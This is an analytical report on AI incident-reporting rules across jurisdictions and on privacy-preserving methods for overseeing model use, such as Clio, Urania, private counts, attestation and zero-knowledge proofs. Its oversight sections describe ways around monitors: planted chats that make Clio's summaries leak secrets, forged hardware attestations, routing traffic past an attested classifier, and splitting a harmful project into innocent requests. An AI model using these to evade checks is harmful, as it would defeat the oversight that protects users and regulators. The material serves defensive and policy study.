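The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. They must report "serious incidents", meaning malfunctions and other events that directly or indirectly cause death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Indirect harm includes a patient's injury after a doctor relied on a system's wrong analysis of a scan, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

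Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whatever product the model is in. They report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause and describe the inputs and outputs involved, which is hard to do without logs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

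California's SB 53 is narrower. Since January 2026 it has applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. They must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The report can be very short. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

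New York's RAISE Act requires the same four items, as IRMI shows, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Amendments signed in March 2026 let the state's Department of Financial Services write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but its rules concern cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of more than 1 million citizens' personal information (Morgan Lewis, 2025). The deadline depends on the type of operator (Mayer Brown, 2025), and foreign companies operating networks in China must report too (Morgan Lewis, 2025). An injury caused by an AI agent would probably fall outside these rules if no network was breached or disrupted.

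| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority, or usually the AI Office if the provider also made the model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | August 2026 on paper, perhaps December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2025 |
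| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat, to the appropriate authorities | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| China, incident reporting measures | Network operators | Provincial internet regulator; sector authority and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 1 November 2025 |

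### When Article 73 takes effect

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The postponement covers three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 73, the incident-reporting rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats incident reporting as binding since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products.

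Two other provisions count against that reading. The article that defines which systems are high-risk has also been postponed. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts most high-risk systems sold before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under a literal reading, a company that sells loan-scoring software today does not yet have to report under Article 73. A court might disagree, but companies have a plausible argument for waiting until December 2027.

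The duty to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months has also moved to the later dates, so a company that reports an incident now may lack the evidence to explain it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, although developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

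### One failure in three countries

Suppose an American developer sells a personal assistant, built on its own frontier model, that can order medicines. After an update in December 2026, the assistant sometimes goes ahead with an order that the user has cancelled. Three people, in Lyon, Pune and Fresno, California, take the wrong dose as a result and spend a night in hospital.

The patient in Lyon uses the assistant through a pharmacy chain with zero data retention (ZDR). The patient in Pune uses it through a health insurer, and the developer keeps the insurer's logs in Mumbai for 30 days. The patient in Fresno has a consumer account, and the developer stores her chats in the United States until she deletes them.

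The developer must report the injury in Lyon to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model played a part, because the Commission's draft guidance treats a condition requiring hospital treatment as serious harm to health. An ordinary personal assistant is probably not a high-risk system. If it were, the developer would still report to the AI Office, because it made both the model and the product. The AI Office would then have to inform the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative has its office. For many American companies that country is Ireland, so the French authority might not learn that a patient was harmed in France.

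If the pharmacy chain had instead built its own high-risk assistant on the developer's model, the chain would report the injury to the French authority, and the developer would report it to the AI Office.

India does not appear to have a general law requiring reports of AI malfunctions. Directions issued in 2022 require companies to report cyber incidents to the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, within six hours. The directions are aimed at attacks and security breaches, and nobody attacked this system.

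Whether the developer must report to California depends on what "loss of control" means. If the term covers an assistant that ignores a cancellation, the developer has 15 days to report the injury in Fresno. It may also have to report the other two injuries, because the definition does not appear to require that the harm occur in California. If the term covers only models that escape human control altogether, the developer does not have to report any of the three injuries to California.

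| Patient | Report due | What the developer has in its logs | Main obstacle to using the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | To the AI Office | Account and usage data, no conversation | The developer never stored it |
| Pune | None that clearly applies | Full conversation, for 30 days | The insurer's contract |
| Fresno | To California, if this is "loss of control" | Full conversation, until the user deletes it | None inside the company |

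The developer's own investigators could lawfully combine most of this material. Indian law allows exports by default, so the insurer's contract is the main thing that might keep the Pune conversation in Mumbai. The Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses could cover the account data from Lyon. Only the Lyon conversation is missing, because the developer promised not to store prompts. That promise limits the investigation more than any transfer law does. The pharmacy chain may have kept a copy of the conversation, but it would need a legal basis for sharing health information, most simply the patient's explicit consent.

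Giving logs to a foreign regulator is harder. California requires only a plain description, which the developer can write without including personal data from France. If an American authority ordered the patient's records, the order would be enforceable under the GDPR only through an international agreement. For logs going from the US to Europe, a US statute on stored communications generally bars the providers it covers from volunteering the content of messages without consent, but whether it covers chats with an AI system is unsettled. If the AI Office wanted the Fresno conversation, the developer would be wise to ask for the patient's consent first. The European code lets developers redact reports to comply with other EU law, but it contains no similar permission for Indian or American law.

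### How one pattern becomes three files

The code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's role. A developer with no record of the Lyon conversation might never learn of that role, in which case no deadline would apply. To reduce this risk, the code directs developers to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems.

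Those reports may still describe the same failure in different ways. The pharmacy chain might record a duplicate order, the insurer a dispensing mistake, and the developer's American support staff an ignored cancellation. If the insurer complains after 40 days, the log in Mumbai will already be gone.

Even if everyone describes the failure correctly, each authority may know of at most one patient. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement.

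The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" under Article 73 does not solve this either, because the definition counts only harm in EU member states, not in places like Pune or Fresno. A breach of EU law that harmed people's collective interests in France, Spain and Italy at the same time could qualify.

So only the developer can connect all three cases. Under the code, it can combine similar incidents in one report and should include any patterns that its monitoring has linked to the incident. The code does not specify whether to include harm outside the EU, though a careful developer presumably would. To notice the pattern, the developer's regional teams would have to record the model version and use the same label for "continued after cancellation", much as the insurers in the FDA's Sentinel system use the same diagnosis codes. They could do this without sending each other any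 conversations.

### A US order to keep chats that users had deleted

Investigators want companies to keep logs that privacy law often requires them to delete. For example, in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve consumer chats and API content that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper had argued that deleted chats might show users obtaining its articles.

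The order exempted customers with zero data retention (ZDR) and OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu products. OpenAI contested the order and stored the preserved data separately, where only a small legal and security team could access it. The preservation obligation ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI continued to hold some chats from April to September for the lawsuit, but it no longer had to keep European ones.

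Under the GDPR, a company must not keep personal data longer than necessary and must often erase it on request. One exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. Another covers data needed for legal claims and is not limited to claims under EU or member state law. OpenAI could rely on that exception for chats that might contain newspaper articles. The argument is much weaker for a deleted chat about a doctor's letter from Leipzig, which had nothing to do with the case. No European regulator appears to have ruled on this, and in the meantime OpenAI followed the American order.

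Under the July 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office may order companies under its direct supervision to keep the data and documents it needs to check their compliance. Such an order is based on EU law, so unlike the American order, it falls within the exception. In the example, it could preserve the Pune conversation if the company received it within 30 days, but it could not recover the Lyon conversation.

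A company may also have to stop routine deletions after an incident. Article 73 forbids a provider from altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry before informing the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance gives modifying log files as an example of such a change, but does not state whether letting a 30-day deletion schedule run counts as a modification.

### What a common format can fix

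The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It lists 29 kinds of information that a report can contain. The European Commission intends to align its rules with the framework where possible.

The OECD uses "AI incident" only for events that cause actual harm, and calls potentially harmful ones "AI hazards". Its definition of a serious incident is very close to the AI Act's, but California's differs much more. If the assistant had destroyed three small firms' accounts instead of injuring three patients, this could count as serious harm to property under the OECD definition, and possibly under the AI Act's. California would require no report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

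Shared definitions would make national figures comparable, and a shared form could include the model version and the type of failure. If the AI Office and California both received forms listing the same version and type of failure, and were allowed to exchange them, an official could see within minutes that the cases in Lyon and Fresno might be related. Countries outside the OECD, such as India, could use the form too.

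A form cannot create a duty to report, however, so the Pune incident would still go unreported unless India passed a law or the insurer volunteered. Nor can a form move the underlying evidence across borders. The space for the Lyon patient's inputs would stay empty, and a French official who read about the Fresno case would still need a lawful way to see the conversation. For a malfunction like this one, a summary might be enough to justify withdrawing the update, but finding out why the assistant ignored the cancellation would require seeing the conversations or reproducing the fault.

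### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as using the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI". The difference reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", not a narrower scope.

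Neither quoted statement defines an incident, names the officials who will answer, or mentions sharing logs. The headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, which suggests quick warnings between governments. Such warnings would help if an AI agent from one country damaged computer systems in the other and officials feared a deliberate attack. The channel would be less useful for investigating the cause, because Chinese law still forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

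*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but neither government appears to have explained how the incident channel works or whether anyone has used it.

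## Which methods allow oversight without access to private content?

Several methods let an overseer learn how people use a model, or check that a safeguard ran, without reading anyone's chats. The overseer could be the developer's own safety team, its team in another region, a rival company or a regulator. These methods reveal trends well but are mostly bad at finding a single offender, because many protect privacy by hiding whatever only one person did.

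| Method | What the overseer learns | Whom it must trust | Cost | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated summaries | Descriptions of large groups of chats | The company that stores the chats, and the models that summarise them | About $49 per 100,000 chats in 2024 | At Anthropic |
| Summaries with differential privacy | Vaguer descriptions | The company that stores the chats | Loss of rare topics | At Google |
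| Private counts | Totals with added noise | The regions or devices that do the counting | Some accuracy | At Google |
| Private matching | Which of its own indicators another party also holds | The other party, to submit a genuine list | Seconds of computing for thousands of indicators | For checking leaked passwords |
| Trusted hardware with attestation | Which program ran, and whatever that program releases | The chip maker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine | 1–3% of speed if well configured | In some Google phone services |
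| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated calculation was correct | Whoever supplies the inputs | Too high for large models | Not at the major AI providers |

### Clio's summaries of chats

Anthropic built Clio so that Claude could read chats and staff would see only general descriptions of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain the steps. Suppose the woman in Leipzig had asked Claude about her doctor's letter:

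1. A small, cheap model reads her chat and extracts a short summary without private details, such as "explain a medical letter in plain German".
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers, and an algorithm clusters the closest ones.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description.
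5. A final check by a model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.

An analyst would then see a title such as "help people understand medical documents" and the number of chats in the cluster.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them into the correct subject out of 20, with similar accuracy in every language. On artificial chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed this partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test chats. Human reviewers checked Clio's summaries of 200 real chats and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. An audit of 5,000 chats found no private information in the final descriptions.

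To catch offenders, Anthropic's safety team uses Clio with fewer privacy protections. The team turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. In this mode Clio exposed a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single chat broke the rules. Anthropic investigated the accounts and banned them. A few authorised staff can still read flagged chats.

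Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many chats. Nor does it work under zero data retention (ZDR), since there are no stored chats to summarise.

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions to omit private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system by planting chats designed to make its summaries reveal someone else's secrets. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial target chats. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them at once.

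### Urania's formal guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces those instructions with differential privacy, which limits how much any one chat can change the published result. Kairouz helped design it, so the attack on Clio came partly from people with a competing system. Urania clusters the chats with an algorithm that adds noise to the centre of each cluster, then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters that now look too small. For each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per sampled chat from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. The model that writes the description receives only those keywords, so a planted chat cannot make it repeat another user's words.

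This protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Without noise, the share was 91%. With the weakest privacy setting they tested it was 72%, and with the strongest it was 8%, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was not very strict, because its privacy parameters add up to 5, which allows one chat to change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150.

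Google has since used Urania under a much stricter limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They kept the total privacy parameter at or below 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of a result by only about 4%. They still obtained roughly 800 clusters without looking at an image or a prompt. This was presumably possible in part because they drew a random sample from a far larger number of conversations, which makes it uncertain whether any given conversation was included.

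Liu and colleagues describe Urania's guarantee as covering a single conversation, so someone with hundreds of conversations gets less protection. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer formal guarantees. All of these methods would probably miss a kind of misuse practised by only a few people.

### Private counts from five regions

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for plain counts. In the earlier example, innocent customers across all five regions produce an average of 10 suspicious events a week, and a misuse campaign adds 20. The innocent events follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance is also 10.

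Suppose each person can contribute at most one event. The overseer then gets differential privacy if someone adds random noise $Z$ to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution:

$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, e^{-\varepsilon |z|}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z) = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of 1, the noise has a variance of 2. If the regions trust nobody with their true counts, each has to add its own noise before reporting, and the five draws together add a variance of 10. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum, so one draw is enough to protect everyone and the variance stays at 2.

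| Arrangement | Variance from noise | Total variance | Standard deviation | Size of the campaign in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| One central draw | 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Five local draws | 10 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The campaign stands out in all three cases, and a single central draw of noise barely weakens the alarm. The regions do not need a trusted party to add this noise. Each region can add noise with a variance of 0.4 to its count before masking it, and the variances add up to 2.

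A single offender who causes one event raises the expected total from 10 to 11, a change too small to detect against a standard deviation of 3.5. More noise-free data would not solve this, because the guarantee limits any one person's effect on the published total.

The limit of one event per person also hides repetition, because someone who sends 500 variations of a forbidden request counts only once. The system could let each person contribute up to 20 events, but the same privacy guarantee would then need noise with a variance of $2 \times 20^2 = 800$, or a standard deviation of about 28, which would obscure the campaign's signal.

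Whether the count reveals a campaign therefore depends on what the system treats as a person. In the five-region example, the 20 extra events shared a payment card. If they came from 20 throwaway accounts and the system protects each account, the count reveals the campaign. If the system protects each cardholder, the noise hides the campaign, as intended. Repeated reports also weaken the protection. Someone who contributes an event every week for a year has a combined privacy parameter of up to 52.

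Google applies private counts to safety tools on phones. Android's SafetyCore service checks for unwanted content on the phone, so its developers cannot see what it catches or misses. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which each phone sends one encrypted message, and small groups of phones help the server decrypt only the noisy total. Google wants to use these totals to measure how often SafetyCore's classifiers are right and adjust their thresholds.

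### Private matching of threat indicators

Two companies can check whether they have banned the same fraudster by using a protocol called private set intersection. It compares their lists of indicators, such as card numbers, email addresses or IP addresses, and reveals the matches while hiding the rest of each list. The companies could not find these matches from counts.

Scrambling the indicators with an ordinary hash function, which turns each one into a fixed code, would not be enough. There are only about 4.3 billion IP addresses of the older type, so the recipient could hash them all and look up the answers. The standard remedy is for both sides to add a secret key. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know which of its banned cards Anthropic had banned too:

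1. Both companies turn each card number $x$ into a number $H(x)$ by the same public rule.
2. OpenAI raises each number to a secret power $a$ and sends the results, $H(x)^a$.
3. Anthropic raises these to its own secret power $b$ and returns $H(x)^{ab}$ in the same order. It also sends its own cards as $H(y)^b$, in random order.
4. OpenAI raises Anthropic's numbers to the power $a$ and looks for values that appear in both lists.

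A card on both lists produces the same final value for both companies because the order in which the two powers are applied makes no difference. As with secure aggregation, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. With a toy limit of 23, suppose the shared card is converted to 3, OpenAI's secret power is 5 and Anthropic's is 7. OpenAI sends $3^5$, which wraps around to 13, and Anthropic returns $13^7$, which wraps around to 9. For its own copy of the card, Anthropic sends $3^7$, which wraps around to 2, and OpenAI computes $2^5$, which also wraps around to 9. With numbers of realistic size, neither company can work out the other's secret power.

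OpenAI learns which of its cards match and how long Anthropic's list is, while Anthropic learns only the length of OpenAI's list. If Anthropic returned OpenAI's numbers in random order, OpenAI would learn how many cards match but not which ones.

Two regional archives of the same company could also use the protocol to get the shared identifier that the pooled alarm needs. The computation takes a few seconds for lists of thousands of indicators. Google uses a related protocol to tell people whether their passwords have leaked. In the cases Anthropic has published, however, other organisations passed on their leads as ordinary tips.

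The protocol finds only exact matches, so it works for card numbers but does poorly with reworded prompts. A dishonest participant could add guesses to its list to find out whether the other company has banned a particular person. The companies would have to limit the size of each list and perhaps require evidence that the indicators are real. In Europe they would also need a legal basis, because a match reveals information about an identifiable customer.

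### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment can process readable chats while keeping them from the company that runs the machine. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is happening inside:

1. When the protected part of the processor starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
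3. The overseer, or a customer's computer, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has approved.
4. If they agree, it releases the key that decrypts the data.

The approved program determines what data leaves the hardware. It could release only noisy counts, or report a single account that sent 500 variations of a forbidden request while keeping everyone else's chats hidden. This flexibility is the main advantage over differential privacy for catching misuse, but it means somebody has to inspect the program.

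Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones, uses the kind of system described earlier, in which only noisy totals leave the hardware. Google publishes the relevant code. Google's developers can change the question they ask the model inside the hardware, but Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that even a question aimed at one user would not reveal that user's answer. They give a privacy parameter of 1 per user, although the technical paper on this kind of system describes a guarantee for each upload.

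Publishing the code would be riskier for misuse detection, because attackers could study the classifier for gaps. A developer could instead show the code to an auditor in confidence. But every update changes the fingerprint, so the auditor would have to approve each new version, possibly during an attack. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved challenges.

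The hardware slows a model very little if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and 3% on eight. Standard software that had not been adapted lost 30–40%, and training lost 10–13%. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of protection. They tested only one machine, so the results are weak evidence of how models perform when they run across several.

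Some phone services already run this way. InfoQ (2025) describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives features on Pixel 10 phones access to larger models in the cloud. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address from Google. This protects privacy but removes one of the signals developers use to link fraudulent accounts.

Business customers mostly lack access to attested inference. Ansari rates it as near-term, meaning the technology exists but would take roughly two to three years to integrate. None of the four providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered it through its ordinary API, which Ansari attributes to the companies' product decisions. The evidence comes from company documents saved on 22 May 2026, before Anthropic introduced its customer-held logs. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of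 the twenty and agreed on five.

### Weaknesses in trusted hardware

The chips protect data well against remote intruders but much less against someone who can open the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract Intel's signing keys from a fully updated machine and could then forge attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without protection. AMD's chips were vulnerable to the same kind of observation.

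Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, because they expect customers to trust whoever runs the data centre. A software update cannot fix the flaw, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now. Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP server chips.

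This matters a great deal when the overseer distrusts the operator. If a German regulator wanted to check an American developer's servers in Frankfurt, the developer or its cloud company would have the physical access the attack requires. The regulator could accept attestations only from specific chips it knows are in a secure building, as some blockchain projects now do. It would still have to trust American chip makers, which a government worried about foreign control might refuse to do.

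Combining trusted hardware with encryption reduces the damage if the hardware is compromised. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new leaks in trusted hardware, so their system also encrypts each phone's contribution with secure aggregation. The server then never holds an individual's data in readable form, even inside the protected hardware. Secure aggregation works for sums, but a classifier that evaluates a whole chat still needs the text.

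### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer would first publish a commitment, a code that fixes the parameters of its misuse classifier without revealing them. For each request, the company running the system would prove a statement such as "the committed classifier scored this hidden prompt below the alarm threshold". A regulator could check the proof without seeing the prompt or the classifier.

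The prover has to turn the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and prove that they all hold. Ansari reports that for frontier models this takes orders of magnitude more time and computing than would be commercially viable. For example, if the overhead were a thousandfold, an answer that took 10 seconds to generate would take nearly three hours to prove on the same hardware. None of the four providers offered such proofs. Ansari rates these proofs as needing research, which on the paper's scale means roughly five to ten years, and gives the same rating to certificates that tie each output to its input, model and hardware.

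Researchers have produced proofs for small models, and some try to reduce the computation required by proving only selected parts of a calculation. An overseer might therefore get useful proofs about a small classifier long before anyone can prove the computations of the large model it monitors.

Neither proofs nor attestation shows that every request went through the check. An operator could run the approved classifier on most traffic and send the rest to another machine. To detect this, the overseer would need an independent count of requests, perhaps from billing records, to compare with the number of proofs or attested checks.

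### Outside researchers and Claude's chats

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's chats without seeing them: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups used Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights.

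Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every chat, such as what task the user was working on. The researchers first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 chats per group and gave the researchers only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford group, for example, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the chats.

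The groups had trouble wording their questions. Questions that worked on WildChat sometimes gave misleading categories for Claude's chats, and nobody could read those chats to find out why. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in each chat, Claude will find one even in ordinary chats. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected such an error. An auditor who asked a badly worded safety question could similarly report a lot of harm that never happened.

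The pilot shows that outsiders can get answers without access to the data, but it was a weak test of independent oversight. Anthropic chose the groups, drew the samples, ran the model and reviewed the results before anyone else saw them. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed because they described how people had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers about each change, but they could not have detected an undisclosed one. The samples also left out business and API customers, whose chats are most affected by regional storage and ZDR. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive.

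Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London try to identify users from the results. In two weeks the team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more of the small groups that a safety auditor might want to find.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who plant chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling dates only afterwards and the random sample would leave out most planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of chats. Urania's guarantee would hold no matter how many chats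 an attacker planted, but the auditor would see fewer rare topics.

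## Can customers keep the logs while the developer runs the detection?

Customers can keep the logs while the developer's software searches them for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering this to businesses in autumn 2026. Only the customer's staff can then read the conversations. This suits a bank that fears someone has stolen its credentials, but it works much less well if the customer is the attacker or if an attack spans several customers.

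### How the retention dispute developed

The dispute began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic started to require 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that have abilities well beyond those of earlier generations, for example in cybersecurity, and would do more harm if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model that has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic added versions 5.1 on 31 August and 5.2 on 9 November.

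The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn on retention in at least one workspace to use the new models. On Microsoft's cloud, they had to create a separate subscription. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike its requirement to retain logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, where the company warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

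OpenAI did not adopt a retention rule like Anthropic's. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. It adds that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic customers who were unhappy with that rule.

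A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the required logs themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, and eight members of a security group for large US banks had helped define who could see what. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from business customers.

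Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable for their own internal applications. This is hard to reconcile with its statement less than a month earlier that retention was essential. Perhaps Anthropic thought these customers posed little risk, or perhaps it accepted some extra risk for a few months to keep them.

OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in late November.

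### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's August announcement explained little about how PSP works. Its later implementation guide is more specific, according to a summary by a consultancy, Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. For a customer with ZDR, the data take this path:

1. The customer sends a prompt, the model answers, and OpenAI's usual classifiers check the exchange.
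2. If a classifier refers the exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

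The customer can also add its own encryption key, so OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone. If the customer thinks an alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI the relevant conversations as part of an appeal, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's usual exception for images of possible child abuse still applies.

Because of the second step, the customer's storage does not hold every exchange. This hardly affects the detection of someone who sends 500 variations of a forbidden request. The classifiers would probably refer many of them, and even if they referred none, a 5% random sample would include about 25.

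It matters more for a harmful project that someone has cut into ten innocent-looking requests. A monitor needs at least two of the ten to see any connection. If the classifiers refer none of them and the sample is again 5% (an invented rate), the chance of recording at least two is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.086$$

or about 9%. OpenAI could improve on this by having its classifiers refer everything on a sensitive subject, however harmless it looks. How well PSP detects such projects therefore depends on how readily the classifiers refer, and on the real sampling rate.

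OpenAI has also published a technical white paper, and its API terms cite Appendix A of that paper for details of Private Retention with PSP, the arrangement that OpenAI can impose on a customer by written notice. Under this arrangement, OpenAI stores logs that include flagged content and a sample of requests.

In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option in which it would store the content and the customer would control the keys. Private Retention may not be that option, because the terms do not mention customer keys in connection with it. The terms also let staff read the logs when the law requires it. That exception would have little purpose if OpenAI could never decrypt the logs, although it may only cover reports of child abuse images. A customer that OpenAI moves to Private Retention should ask who holds the keys.

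### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

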